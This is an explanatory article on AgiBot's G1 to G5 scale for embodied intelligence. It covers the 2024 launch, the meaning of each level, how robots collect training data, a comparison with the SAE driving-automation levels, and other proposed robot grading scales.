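# AgiBot's G1 to G5 roadmap for embodied intelligence

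## AgiBot, Peng Zhihui and the August 2024 launch

The G1 to G5 roadmap is a five-stage scale for embodied intelligence, AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, presented it on 18 August 2024 in an online launch that also introduced five new robots. *Zhiyuan Robotics Unveils Five New Humanoid Robots, Open-Source Plans, and Outlines Technology* (McKay, 2024) describes a scale that starts with basic automation at G1 and ends at G5 with autonomous robots that can take on a wide range of tasks. AgiBot claimed at the launch that it had made progress at G2 and G3.

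The labels refer to stages of ability, but they are easy to mistake for product names. AgiBot's own range includes a robot named G1, and its online shop also features a wheeled G2. The rival firm Unitree (2024) had released a humanoid named G1 that May. Level G1 has no connection with any of these machines.

### The company and its founders

AgiBot's Chinese name is Zhiyuan (智元), and some English reports call it Zhiyuan Robotics. At the company's first launch, in August 2023, Peng explained that *zhi* stands for intelligence and that the character for *yuan* looks like a figure on two legs. The English name joins "bot" to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Xinzhiyuan's *天才少年稚晖君智元机器人走路进场!AI模型做大脑,目标售价20万以内*, a report on that launch, dates the company's founding to the end of February 2023. AgiBot's first humanoid, the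 A1, walked on stage six months later.

Peng was already well known in Chinese technology. According to TMTPost's *AGIBOT Launches Five New Commercial Humanoid Robots*, Peng studied at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, then worked at the AI laboratory of the phone maker OPPO and later at Huawei, on its Ascend AI chips and on algorithms. Huawei had hired Peng through "Genius Youth", its recruitment scheme for top talent, and people continued to use that label for Peng. Many Chinese readers knew Peng better by the online name Zhihuijun, and Xinzhiyuan used a nickname that translates roughly as "wild Iron Man".

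Peng founded AgiBot with Deng Taihua, another former Huawei engineer, who runs it as chief executive. Jiang (2024), in *Former Huawei ‘Genius Youth’ recruit launches humanoid robots to rival Tesla’s Optimus*, and McKay both call Peng the founder, while Wang (2026), in *智元官宣新品,加速具身智能商业化*, calls Deng the founder. Peng has led the technology and explained it in public. Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026) lists him as co-founder, president and chief technology officer.

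Peng's team was already describing progress in stages at the 2023 launch, a year before the roadmap. It presented a library of basic robot operations, which it named "Meta Skills", and compared their development to the climb from L1 to L5 in self-driving cars. The team argued that a robot fit for every setting could not be developed in one step. A robot could decide for itself which operations in its library to string together, and each new operation would multiply the tasks it could do. Ten skills allow 100,000 sequences of five steps, and twenty allow 3.2 million. Xinzhiyuan's word "exponential" is a little loose for this kind of growth, and most of those sequences would be useless, but a robot that can combine a small set of reusable actions sensibly can still do many tasks.

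AgiBot was also entering a field that Chinese governments had begun to favour. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces official backing to at least May 2023, when the Beijing city government listed embodied intelligence among research paths to explore. That November, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large AI models.

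### The launch

AgiBot held the August 2024 event to sell robots, and the roadmap was one of many items on the programme. The company presented five robots from two families, Yuanzheng (also rendered in English reports as "Expedition" or "Raise") and Lingxi. The A2, a service robot for reception desks, acted as a host. The others were a wheeled factory robot, a heavy lifter still in development, an open-source model for developers and a cheaper model for collecting data.

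Peng told the audience that the year's slogan was "First Year of Commercialization for AGIBOT" and called commercial use the most important proof of the company's value. Jiang Qingsong, the vice president in charge of marketing, said AgiBot expected to ship about 300 robots in 2024, roughly 200 on two legs and 100 on wheels. Mass production of the two-legged models was to start in October at around 100 a month. Jiang added that the final figure would certainly be higher. AgiBot later said it had built 962 robots by mid-December, a figure that is not directly comparable with the shipment forecast.

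Cai and Li (2024), in *智元发布五款商用人形机器人，商业化加速落地*, a brokerage note from the day after the launch, report that AgiBot planned to sell to businesses before consumers, mainly for service work and industry. TMTPost counted seven rounds of financing for the company, then eighteen months old, and put its reported valuation above $1 billion.

AgiBot also promised to release some of its work for free. By the end of September it would publish the code of AimRT, its framework for communication between the parts of a robot's software. Around the same time it would publish everything needed to build the Lingxi X1, from design files to basic control algorithms. In the fourth quarter it would release a data set with more than a million entries from real robots and tens of millions from simulation. It also introduced AIDEA, a system for collecting and processing robot training data.

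### Embodied intelligence and its appetite for data

Hannas and colleagues take their definition of embodied intelligence from two Chinese researchers, Lu Cewu and Wang He. They define an embodied system as one that perceives and acts through a physical body, and whose intelligent behaviour and adaptability come from interacting with its surroundings. *具身智能机器人技术演进与未来展望* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a shorter definition from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that sets technical standards, which describes embodied intelligence as AI fused with a physical entity, able to interact with the physical world on its own and adapt to its environment. Both definitions require adaptation, so a welding arm that repeats one programmed path would not qualify, even though it has a body. This makes basic automation, the starting point of AgiBot's scale, a borderline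 case.

In one of Peng's examples from 2023, a robot has to put the rubbish on a table into a bin. An engineer can program this by specifying the positions of the rubbish and the bin and every movement between them, but if someone then moves the bin half a metre, the robot drops the rubbish on the floor. A robot that copes with the moved bin shows generalisation, which is success on objects, places or tasks that nobody programmed or trained it for. It has zero-shot ability if it can clear away, with no examples, a crushed carton of a kind absent from its training, and few-shot ability if a person must first guide its arm through the job a handful of times.

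At the launch, AgiBot claimed abilities that fell well short of doing a whole chore. McKay reports zero-shot and few-shot ability in tasks such as grasping and pose estimation (working out where an object is and which way it is turned). Generalisation has remained a problem for the whole industry. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that many AI models come close to 100% success in a fixed setting, given enough data and dedicated training, but that the rate falls very noticeably once the object or the surroundings change (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *2026世界机器人大会 专题*).

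Part of the rubbish problem had become easier by 2023. Peng pointed out that a large model trained on text and images has already learned what rubbish and bins are, so nobody has to explain them to the robot. Such a model has had far less chance to learn the movement, such as how wide to open the gripper or how hard to squeeze a carton. In Yicai Global's *AgiBot Unit Maniformer Debuts Data Platform to Address Embodied AI Training Bottleneck*, Yao Maoqing, an AgiBot senior vice president who also heads its data company Maniformer, contrasts the vast internet data used to train language models with the scarce records of real interaction that robots need.

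Robot makers produce the recordings themselves, largely by hand. Zhongxin Jingwei, a Chinese financial news service, describes an AgiBot operator using hand controls to steer a vacuum cleaner on a robot's arm towards a piece of litter, which is in a different place in each recording. One operator can make several hundred such recordings in a day. At 300 a day, one person would need more than nine years without a day off to make a million.

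AIDEA is AgiBot's attempt to turn this into an industrial process. In the version now on sale, an operator wears motion-capture equipment or a virtual-reality headset and the robot copies the operator's movements, a technique called teleoperation. The software sets the collection tasks, receives the uploads and passes them to people who check and label them by hand.

Yao told Zhongxin Jingwei that the company first trains the model on as much data as possible, to give it a basic grasp of its environment, and then on a much smaller set of high-quality recordings of a particular skill. For pouring water, the collectors vary the kettle, table surface, lighting, positions and pouring angle, and a few hundred recordings are then enough for the robot to pour fairly well. Ruan Cheng, who runs the data-collection centre, declined to turn this into a general rule. The number depends on the task and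 the standard expected, and Ruan thinks it may rise as people ask more of humanoid robots. The robot also needs the broad initial training, so the skill requires more data in total than those few hundred recordings.

The roadmap depends on this supply of data because level G3, according to McKay, consists of "end-to-end task learning", in which one model turns sensor input directly into robot movement, without separately designed steps between. Xu and colleagues credit this approach with a simple structure and some potential to generalise, but they warn that it needs a great deal of real-world interaction data and that collection and computing costs rise steeply. Engineers need less data if they split the work between a model that plans and others that move the body, since each part trains separately. However, Xu and colleagues say that errors then build up between the parts and the system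 generalises poorly across varied tasks. A company that wants broad generalisation from an end-to-end model therefore has a strong reason to invest in data early, as AgiBot did.

As promised, AgiBot opened its real-robot data set, AgiBot World, at the end of 2024. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) reports over a million trajectories, each a record of a robot carrying out a task, across 217 tasks in five kinds of setting. It describes the data set as ten times the scale of existing ones.

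### The purpose of the scale and the forecast for homes

*Shanghai's first humanoid robot factory prepares for delivery*, a Shanghai Municipal Government page carrying a report from the newspaper The Paper, says AgiBot intended the scale to standardise how people measure embodied intelligence and to guide product research and development. The first purpose is much harder to achieve. A company can guide its own research with loosely worded stages because its engineers know what the stages mean. A common measure needs agreed tasks and pass marks, so that two strangers examining the same robot assign it the same level. The launch reports from TMTPost, McKay and Shanghai Municipal Government specify neither the tasks nor the pass marks. On that evidence, the August 2024 scale was usable as a development plan but still only a proposal for a common measure.

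Peng also predicted that humanoid robots could be in homes within five to eight years, which means between 2029 and 2032. TMTPost does not say how many homes Peng had in mind or what the robots would do there, so the forecast will be hard to mark right or wrong. Wang Xingxing's forecast of August 2026 is more specific about what the robots would do. Wu and colleagues report that Wang described the real breakthrough as a robot that can enter any unfamiliar home and complete about 80% of everyday tasks from spoken instructions. Wang expected the industry to take off in two to three years at the fastest and five to ten at the slowest, which means between 2028 and 2036. Peng's window falls inside that range, but TMTPost does not connect it to any level of the roadmap, so it is unclear what level a robot would have to reach before it could work in a home.

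## What each level from G1 to G5 claims

AgiBot's public wording for the levels amounts to four short phrases. McKay describes G1 as basic automation, G2 as "generalizable atomic skills," G3 as "end-to-end task learning," and G5 as "highly generalized, autonomous robots" with a wide range of tasks, but does not describe G4. Among other accounts of the launch, Inspenet's *Agibot introduced 5 new humanoid robots with Artificial Intelligence advances* names the roadmap but defines none of its levels, and Cai and Li's brokerage note leaves it out. To work out how a robot at each level gets its skills, readers have to rely on the ordinary meaning of these phrases and on what AgiBot and others have written about the same techniques.

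### Level G1: basic automation

In the simplest kind of automation, a robot repeats movements specified by an engineer and cannot generalise. Xu and colleagues write that the first industrial robots, such as Unimate of 1959, followed preset steps or reproduced movements that a person had taught them. These robots did a single task in a standardised setting, without sensing their surroundings.

From the mid-1960s, sensors let some robots react to small changes, but Xu and colleagues add that these machines still served dedicated tasks and could not learn. A modern factory arm that uses a camera to correct its aim by a centimetre or two is much like these early robots. It is unclear where level G1 stops, because "basic automation" might or might not cover such an arm.

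### Level G2: generalisable atomic skills

An atomic skill is a small action, such as grasping or inserting, that can form part of many longer tasks. A G1 robot may pick up the same bolt repeatedly, but its grasp works only on that bolt in that place. At G2, the grasp must also work on other objects, in other places and as part of other tasks.

McKay does not report what sequences the skills. AgiBot had presented one approach a year earlier with EI-Brain, the control system of its first humanoid. Jiazi Guangnian's *具身智能即将为通用机器人补全最后一块拼图* (2023), an article AgiBot republished on its site, describes four layers. A "brain" on the robot interprets the request and plans the steps, with help from a larger "super-brain" in the cloud if it lacks the necessary general knowledge. A "cerebellum" turns the plan and sensor readings into movement commands, and a "brainstem" controls the motors. The planning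 layers do not depend on a particular robot body, and the lower layers do not have to plan the whole task.

AgiBot used two measures for this design. The "task generalisation rate" measures how well the upper layers handle new phrasings and surroundings, and the "task execution success rate" measures how often the body carries out the plan. Separating them is useful because a robot can understand "put the mug by the sink" and still drop the mug. EI-Brain came before the roadmap, so it is evidence of how AgiBot expected to combine skills, not a definition of G2.

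The skills can come from hand-written code or from training. Xu and colleagues cite the Chinese robot maker Galbot. In its system, a large model at the top calls on a middle layer of skills, including grasping, opening fridges and folding clothes, which Galbot developed with synthetic data from simulation. A robot can therefore learn all its skills and still fit the description of G2.

### Level G3: end-to-end task learning

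At level G3, the robot learns the whole task with a single end-to-end model instead of separate skills for grasping, lifting and placing.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, released in July 2023, is a well-known example of the method. Its developers took a model trained on images and text from the internet, then trained it further on both internet data and robot movements written as strings of symbols for coordinates and rotation angles. The model could then produce a movement much as it produced a sentence. Jiazi Guangnian reports that RT-2 kept a fairly high success rate with objects, backgrounds and settings absent from its robot training data, far above the models its developers used for comparison.

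This took a lot of data. Google spent 17 months collecting 130,000 recordings from 13 robots for RT-2 and its predecessor, RT-1. The recordings also have to show long enough tasks, and *AgiBot World Colosseo* criticises existing data sets for relying on short tasks in tightly controlled laboratories. Training a model only on recordings of a robot lifting one block does little to prepare it to clear a whole table.

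AgiBot later adopted a similar training method. AgiBot's Ruan Cheng, quoted in Zhongxin Jingwei, compares it to teaching a child to cook. The child first learns to recognise vegetables, meat and seasonings, then hears the steps, and finally practises at the stove.

A level G3 robot uses an end-to-end model, so there is no hand-over from a planner to a set of skills. This removes one source of error but makes faults harder to trace. If a level G2 robot drops a cup, an engineer can check whether the planner chose the wrong skill or the grasp failed. Xu and colleagues describe end-to-end models as black boxes whose intermediate steps can't be inspected in this way.

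It is less clear that level G3 is more general than level G2. McKay uses the word "generalizable" in the phrase for level G2 but not in the one for level G3. A robot that had learned one task end to end might qualify for level G3 and still be less versatile than a level G2 robot with a good library of skills.

### Levels G4 and G5

The launch reports from McKay and Inspenet do not define level G4, though AgiBot may well have defined it on stage or on a slide. G4's place in the sequence suggests something broader than learning individual tasks and narrower than level G5, but anything more specific would be a guess.

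In October 2024 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association published a voluntary group standard that also has stages named G1 to G5. Xu and colleagues summarise that standard without connecting it to AgiBot's roadmap. Its G4 may therefore mean something different, so the standard cannot fill the gap in AgiBot's roadmap.

For level G5, AgiBot described a result and not a method, and McKay does not report how much human help the robot may have.

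In August 2026, Wang He, the founder of Galbot, offered a goal that is more specific than AgiBot's phrase for level G5 and much easier to test. According to KrASIA's *What, exactly, should count as the “ChatGPT moment” for embodied intelligence?*, Wang wants robots to perform common skills that they have never specifically learned (zero-shot generalisation), and wants ordinary users to be able to teach them new movements. A tester could start to check the first part by choosing a common skill, confirming that it was absent from the training data and counting the robot's successes.

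### AgiBot's claim of progress at levels G2 and G3

AgiBot based its claim of progress in August 2024 on zero-shot and few-shot ability in tasks such as pose estimation and grasping. An object's pose is usually six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. To grasp the object, the robot then has to choose where to place its fingers, and it can still knock the object over even if it got the pose exactly right.

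Grasping and pose estimation fit level G2 better than level G3. Grasping is an atomic skill, and pose estimation helps the robot grasp. Neither is a whole task, so even strong results on both would be little evidence of end-to-end task learning.

McKay reports no success rates, number of test objects or comparison with other systems. The launch demonstrations do not make up for this. Cai and Li describe a sketch in which the A2-Max lifted a 40-kilogram flight case. This is evidence of strength but not of generalisation, since a team can rehearse with the same case in the same spot. Jiang's report in the South China Morning Post says AgiBot designed the A2 for work as delicate as threading a needle. Threading a needle demands precision, but it would be zero-shot only if the needle and thread were new to the robot.

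AgiBot has since published the kind of figures that were missing in 2024. Shangguan News's *从“惊艳演示”到“持续作业”* (2026) reports tests of GO-3 Preview, a later AgiBot model, on 100 tasks covering 20 types of skill. The average zero-shot success rate rose from 13.4% to 56.4% as AgiBot added training data. In a separate experiment with larger models, it rose from 56.2% to 73.2%. The best of these models still failed more than a quarter of its attempts, two years after AgiBot first claimed zero-shot ability. However, the 2026 tests may well have been much harder than anything AgiBot tried in 2024.

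### An illustration: clearing cups from a table

The differences between the levels are easier to see in a single chore, such as a robot moving three cups from a table to a tray. This example is not one of AgiBot's tests.

To have a robot clear cups from a table at level G1, an engineer enters the position of each cup and the path of the arm. At level G2, a planner combines four skills in sequence for each cup: find, grasp, carry and place. At level G3, people steer the robot through the whole chore many times, and one model learns from the recordings. At level G5, someone only has to ask the robot to clear the table. The table below leaves out level G4 because its definition is missing.

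| Level | The cup is new | The table is new | The instruction is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | The gripper closes at the programmed height and width, and may miss the cup or crush it. | The stored positions are wrong, and an engineer has to enter new ones. | An engineer has to write a new program. |
| G2 | The robot copes if its grasping skill covers that shape. | The robot finds the cups again and uses the same skills. | The planner can rearrange existing skills to put the cups in the sink, but cannot have them rinsed if the library has no rinsing skill. |
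| G3 | The robot copes if the cup is similar enough to those in its training. | The robot copes if the recordings included tables of different heights and in different light. | The robot copes if its training linked varied instructions to movements. Otherwise people have to record the new chore. |
| G5 | The robot should cope without further training. | The robot should cope without further training. | The robot should work out a chore that nobody has shown it. |

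Small failure rates add up quickly in a chore like this. Moving three cups, with four skills for each, takes twelve steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the chore, the robot clears the table only 54% of the time (0.95^12). To clear it 90% of the time, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.1% at each step. If it can notice a failed step and try it once more, with the same 95% chance, its success rate for the whole chore rises to about 97%.

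A G3 robot doesn't follow a list of steps, but it can still fail partway through a task. If it tips a cup over and its training recordings don't include a tipped cup, it may be unable to continue.

### Whether the levels have to come in order

The best argument for the order is that a robot with a few reliable skills can earn money, and record data while it works, before anyone has built a general one. Jiazi Guangnian pointed out in 2023 that a robot's maker cannot collect much of the data from a factory's work unless the robot takes part in it, and that recordings of human workers only partly fill the gap.

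AgiBot marketed its A2-W factory robot in similar terms. In its product catalogue, the company promises modular "atomic capabilities", updates over the internet and a skill library that grows with use. In December 2024, CNMRA reported on an AgiBot video of the A2 and A2-W storing materials and assembling components, repetitive work that a small set of skills might cover.

There is also some evidence that robots improve with data from their own work. Shangguan News describes a Shanghai convenience store where AgiBot's wheeled G2 robot packs cooked food, fetches goods and restocks shelves. The robot completed 28.6% of its task runs on the first day and a steady 85.7% from the fifth day. The article does not give the number of runs, but the sample may have been very small, since the two figures match two-sevenths and six-sevenths. AgiBot also reported that on some harder tasks, continued improvement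 after deployment gave results 17.7% better than supervised fine-tuning (further training on prepared examples) alone.

By AgiBot's own dates, its learned models came before the main flow of data from customers' sites. The company built a 4,000-square-metre facility for its AgiBot World data set, where people guided robots through chosen tasks. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes the learned model GO-1 as built on that data. In *AGIBOT Declares 2026 "Deployment Year One" at APC 2026*, the company describes a "development-state" loop for 2022 to 2026, followed by a "deployment-state data flywheel" for 2026 to 2030, in which working robots supply the data for better models.

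Other developers have not treated skill libraries as a necessary step either. Xu and colleagues present layered and end-to-end systems as parallel routes. They call layered systems the first choice for today's commercial products and end-to-end systems a long-term direction that only a few leading companies can afford. Google pursued both in 2023. Its PaLM-E model produced plans and relied on separate controllers to move the robot, while RT-2 produced the movements directly. PaLM-E was also one of the models Google used to build RT-2, so some of the work on planning carried over, but as a trained model rather than a library of skills.

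The American company Generalist has also focused on large-scale training. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that Generalist's GEN-0 model performed better as the company added pre-training data and computing time. If a company can get enough data by other means, it has little need to sell level G2 robots first.

The order resembles the history of the field. *Robotic computing system and embodied AI evolution* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a path from traditional robotics to "hierarchical and end-to-end models", which is close to the sequence from G1 to G3. But a newcomer does not have to repeat that history, because it can start from methods and models that others have developed. AgiBot claimed progress at G2 and G3 at the same event, so it was evidently working on both at once.

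G2 and G3 are therefore better understood as two methods than as successive stages, and developers increasingly combine them. Xu and colleagues describe Helix 02, from the American robot maker Figure AI, in which one layer reasons slowly about the goal, another sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second, and a third handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Helix 02 splits the work between layers, as at G2, but the layer that sets the joint targets turns sensor input directly into movement, which is closer to G3.

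AgiBot has moved in the same direction. AgiBot's *The Unity of Reasoning and Action* presents GO-2 as a single system for reasoning and movement, but in October 2026 the company introduced a separate agent, Genie Master, to work alongside GO-3. Genie Master organises long tasks, checks the results and resumes after an interruption. A robot that cleared cups this way would have a planner, as at G2, and a learned model for its movements, as at G3. AgiBot's published wording gives no rule for choosing between the two labels.

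## How the scale compares with self-driving levels and other robot scales

Peng's team made a comparison with self-driving cars in 2023, but it was about AgiBot's library of robot skills. No statement has surfaced in which Peng or AgiBot applies the comparison to G1 to G5, so it is uncertain whether Peng ever did. TMTPost's launch report mentions the roadmap only in passing.

Other robot researchers have openly borrowed from the self-driving levels. Like Peng's team, they tend to treat the levels as successive stages of progress, which contradicts the standard that defines them.

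### What the driving levels define

The driving-automation levels come from J3016, a standard that the engineers' association SAE International first issued in 2014. The April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, sorts driving features by how a person and a machine share the work of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. This work does not include choosing the destination.

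| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver Assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
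| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person who is ready to respond | Limited conditions |
| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive |

The biggest change for the person in the car comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, even though the car steers and brakes. With a Level 3 feature, such as one that drives in slow motorway traffic, the person can stop watching but must take over when the system asks. At Level 4 nobody has to take over. If something breaks, the car brings itself to what SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder and switching on its hazard lights.

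The limited conditions in the last column are a feature's "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the manufacturer designed it to work. A level means little without these conditions. Driverless airport shuttles have been at Level 4 for decades because they run on enclosed tracks, sheltered from traffic and weather. SAE International points out that a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build than such a shuttle.

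SAE International states that a higher level of driving automation does not mean the technology is better, more sophisticated or due to arrive later. Each level describes a feature rather than a whole car, so one car can offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking.

The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it designed the feature, because SAE International considers a conclusive set of tests impossible in practice. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver sits in it. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still expected to take over.

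### J3016 and G1 to G5 side by side

| | SAE J3016 | G1 to G5 |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | How a person and a driving feature share the driving | Mainly how a robot gets its skills, and at level G5 how much it can do |
| Role of the human | Defined at every level | Not defined |
| Limits on setting | The manufacturer defines them for each feature at Levels 1 to 4 | Not defined, though "generalizable" at level G2 implies some variety |
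| What decides the level | The manufacturer's design intent, without a test | No published test or rule |

The lack of a test matters less for J3016 than for AgiBot's roadmap, because a carmaker that labels a feature Level 3 makes a commitment about who watches the road and who takes over. AgiBot could make the same kind of commitment about its robots before it and the rest of the industry agree on tasks and pass marks.

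The robot that clears cups from a table shows what such a commitment might look like. At the equivalent of SAE Level 2, somebody would have to watch for spills. At Level 3, the robot would notice a tipped cup and call for help. At Level 4, it would put down whatever it was holding, move out of the way and wait, with nobody on call. All three versions could run on an end-to-end model, so an owner who knew only that a robot was at level G3 would not know whether they had to stay and watch it.

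The analogy has limits because a wheeled robot in a kitchen can usually stop safely wherever it is, while a car on a motorway cannot. A two-legged robot would also have to keep its balance. A maker of wheeled robots could therefore easily reach the equivalent of Level 4 with a machine that stops safely every few minutes and rarely finishes a job. SAE International says its levels imply no judgement of performance, and leaving performance out would matter a great deal for robots.

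In McKay's account, AgiBot describes robots at level G5 as "autonomous". SAE International avoids the word, partly because people apply it to very different degrees of automation and partly because it obscures whether a machine depends on outside help. AgiBot's 2023 control system, for instance, could consult a larger model in the cloud. By SAE International's reasoning, a robot that needs such a link for an important function would be "cooperative" instead of autonomous.

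### Grading methods or grading results

AgiBot's scale mostly ranks methods, and there is a good case for doing so because present results can be a poor guide to future ability. Ranking vehicle companies by SAE level alone would put the maker of an airport shuttle ahead of a company whose Level 3 car can handle rain and cyclists. Similarly, a robot company could raise its success rate on one production line by scripting every movement, without getting any closer to a robot that can do other work.

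Defining a level by a method also gives engineers more direction than defining it by a score. A team aiming for G3 next knows it has to record whole tasks and train one model on them, while a team aiming for 90% success still has to work out how to get there.

However, a scale based on methods goes out of date as the methods change. Besides layered and end-to-end systems, Xu and colleagues describe a third route, world models, which predict how the surroundings will change and choose actions accordingly. They consider this route to be still at the research stage, but companies are already combining it with the others. Cheng writes in *Is the frontier of humanoid robotics shifting from hardware to intelligence?* that Galbot's AstraBrain combines such prediction with a model that generates actions, and adds a separate module to control the body. The phrases AgiBot has published don't make clear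 which level such a robot would belong to.

A buyer such as a shop owner needs to know how often a robot drops things, what conditions it can't handle and whether an employee has to stand beside it, and gains little from knowing how its software is organised. If every robot needs its own supervisor, the shop saves little or no labour. Regulators have similar concerns. SAE International lists settling the scope of laws and regulations among the purposes of its levels, and a lawmaker would struggle to base a supervision rule on "end-to-end task learning".

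The weakness of grading results is that the results depend heavily on the test. Wang Xingxing pointed out that success rates fall when objects or surroundings change, so a score is only useful to a buyer whose premises resemble the place where the developer measured it.

The two ways of grading can rank the same two robots in opposite orders. In a hypothetical case, a scripted arm at level G1 fails once in 10,000 attempts and a robot with an end-to-end model fails once in 100. If each handles 5,000 identical parts a day, the scripted arm stops about once every two days and the other about 50 times a day, so the scripted arm is the better choice for the factory. If the parts start to arrive at random angles, the scripted arm may miss nearly all of them while the other robot works about as well as before.

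A scripted robot can therefore be more dependable than an end-to-end one, as long as its surroundings don't change. Cheng makes the related point that one successful demonstration means little in a factory, where a robot has to repeat its task reliably at high volume.

AgiBot itself has moved towards judging robots the way buyers do. Its announcement for the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference described its progress as turning abilities into "repeatable real-world workflows" (AGIBOT, 2026). Three months earlier, Deng Taihua had divided the industry's development into periods according to what robots can produce, as reported in *APC2026智元合作伙伴大会成功举行 共启具身智能生产力新时代* (datayuan, 2026). Deng expects robots' productivity to approach the human level between 2026 and 2030, then overtake it in fields such as manufacturing and logistics. Those periods describe a whole industry, though,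 and cannot be used to grade a particular robot.

### Three other robot scales

Three scales published since the roadmap say more than AgiBot's about what a robot at each level should be able to do.

The Chinese Institute of Electronics issued its group standard for humanoid robots, T/CIE 298-2025, in May 2025. By Xu and colleagues' account, it has five levels, L1 to L5, on each of four dimensions:

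- **Perception** starts with a single type of sensing, reaches an understanding of whole scenes at the third level and ends with a robot that builds up its own knowledge.
- **Decision-making** runs from following rules, through planning and learning tasks, to "self-evolution".
- **Execution** goes from basic movement to tool use and then to human-like dexterity.
- **Interaction** begins with responses through a single channel. The third level requires the robot to recognise emotions, and the fifth requires it to coordinate with a group.

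Separate ratings suit machines with uneven abilities. A robot that uses tools well but responds only to typed commands could have a three for execution and a one for interaction. A buyer would see both ratings, whereas AgiBot's scale gives only a single number. However, Xu and colleagues report no rule for combining the four ratings into one overall level. If the lowest rating set the overall level, a warehouse robot that could not recognise emotions would stay below L3 however well it packed boxes.

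*Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) grades robots mainly by the range of tasks they can handle. An L1 robot reliably does one task, such as grasping, even if the lighting or layout changes. An L2 robot breaks an instruction into simpler actions but stays within a fixed library of skills. An L3 robot handles very different kinds of task, such as grasping and dancing, but is not reliable on entirely new ones. An L4 robot can handle a broad range of unseen tasks, and an L5 robot can meet a wide range of people's daily needs. Wang and Sun also assess a robot's senses, its human-like cognition and how quickly it responds to changes.

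Wang and Sun's levels do not correspond one-to-one with AgiBot's. They cite GraspVLA as evidence that existing models meet the demands of L1, their lowest level. GraspVLA can grasp objects at different heights, in different light and against different backgrounds, but cannot do anything else. This ability sounds like a generalisable atomic skill, which is G2 on AgiBot's scale. If the model also turns camera images directly into movement, its method would resemble G3. Wang and Sun treat end-to-end models and systems that plan first as two approaches to the same goal, so a developer could advance on their scale with either.

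A May 2025 paper placed the whole field between L1 and L2. It judged that Figure AI's Helix was approaching L2 because it could split up complex instructions and do a range of indoor tasks. It rated progress towards L3 as weaker, since even the newer models had mostly learned to work in new places and not to do new kinds of work. Many systems also had to finish processing an instruction before they could act on it. AgiBot had claimed progress at G2 and G3 nine months earlier. Both assessments can be right because the two scales define their levels differently.

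Wang and Sun give a driving analogy for each level, but their analogies follow J3016's general idea of increasing independence without its strict division of roles. They compare L3 to a car that handles long motorway journeys "under human monitoring". If a person has to monitor the road, SAE International would classify the feature as Level 2. Their L4 comparison still involves a little human intervention, which SAE International does not expect of the user at Level 4.

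Wang Feng and Mao Sitong's 2026 scale keeps more of that division. Xu and colleagues summarise its five levels as follows:

1. The robot repeats a fixed path or works by remote control, and has no perception.
2. It does one specific task in a structured setting, with basic perception and obstacle avoidance.
3. It understands spoken or written instructions in ordinary language and does several tasks, but a person occasionally has to take over in unfamiliar surroundings.
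4. It plans long tasks in unstructured settings and corrects its own mistakes, and people intervene only in extreme cases.
5. It matches human perception and dexterity, can interact emotionally and is fully autonomous.

Of the three, this scale would be the most useful to someone deciding whether to leave a robot unattended. But it doesn't specify who has to notice a problem, which is central to J3016. "Occasional takeover" could mean that the robot asks for help, or that a person has to watch it all day in case it needs help. The scale's Level 4 is also looser than SAE's. In an example from SAE International, a driving feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over after a failure is classified as Level 3.

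The three scales do not share a common measure. Xu and colleagues find no broad agreement in the field on what to grade, which indicators to use or how to assign a level. A Chinese national standard for grading embodied intelligence is still in preparation.

### Thresholds from rival founders

Two of AgiBot's rivals have each proposed a single threshold instead of a scale. For Wang Xingxing of Unitree, it is a robot that can complete about 80% of everyday tasks in any unfamiliar home. Cheng puts the zero-shot goal of Galbot's Wang He at success rates of 70–80% on common skills that people can learn without special training. Wang He also wants ordinary users to be able to teach robots cheaply. Galbot proposes that users wear a camera while they do a job, so that the model can learn from the unlabelled video.

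Although the percentages look alike, Wang Xingxing's is a share of tasks and Wang He's is a success rate. For example, two robots might each have 20 chores a day. The first always completes the same 16 and can't do the other four, while the second can attempt all 20 but fails at each a fifth of the time. Both complete an average of 16 chores a day, but the first robot's owner knows in advance which four to do by hand, while the second robot's owner has to check everything.

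Both thresholds also depend on the choice of tasks. AgiBot's best average zero-shot result for its GO-3 Preview family, 73.2%, already falls within Wang He's range, but this is not enough to show that AgiBot has met the threshold, because Wang He has not published a list of common skills and AgiBot used its own tests. Depending on how hard the listed skills were, several companies might pass today, or perhaps none.

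A robot that passed with 75% success would still fail one attempt in four, leaving plenty for people to do. It would be much more useful if it could recognise its own failures, because its owner could then do something else until the robot called for help. Neither founder's threshold requires this ability.

### AgiBot's "Level 3" quadruped

In April 2026 AgiBot announced the D2 Max, a four-legged robot for work such as security patrols and industrial inspection, as the world's first "all-terrain Level 3 autonomous quadruped robot" (AGIBOT, 2026). The announcement does not name the scale that "Level 3" refers to. Datayuan's Chinese account of the same event gives no level and describes the D2 series by its abilities, including planning its own tasks, handling unexpected problems and understanding ordinary language.

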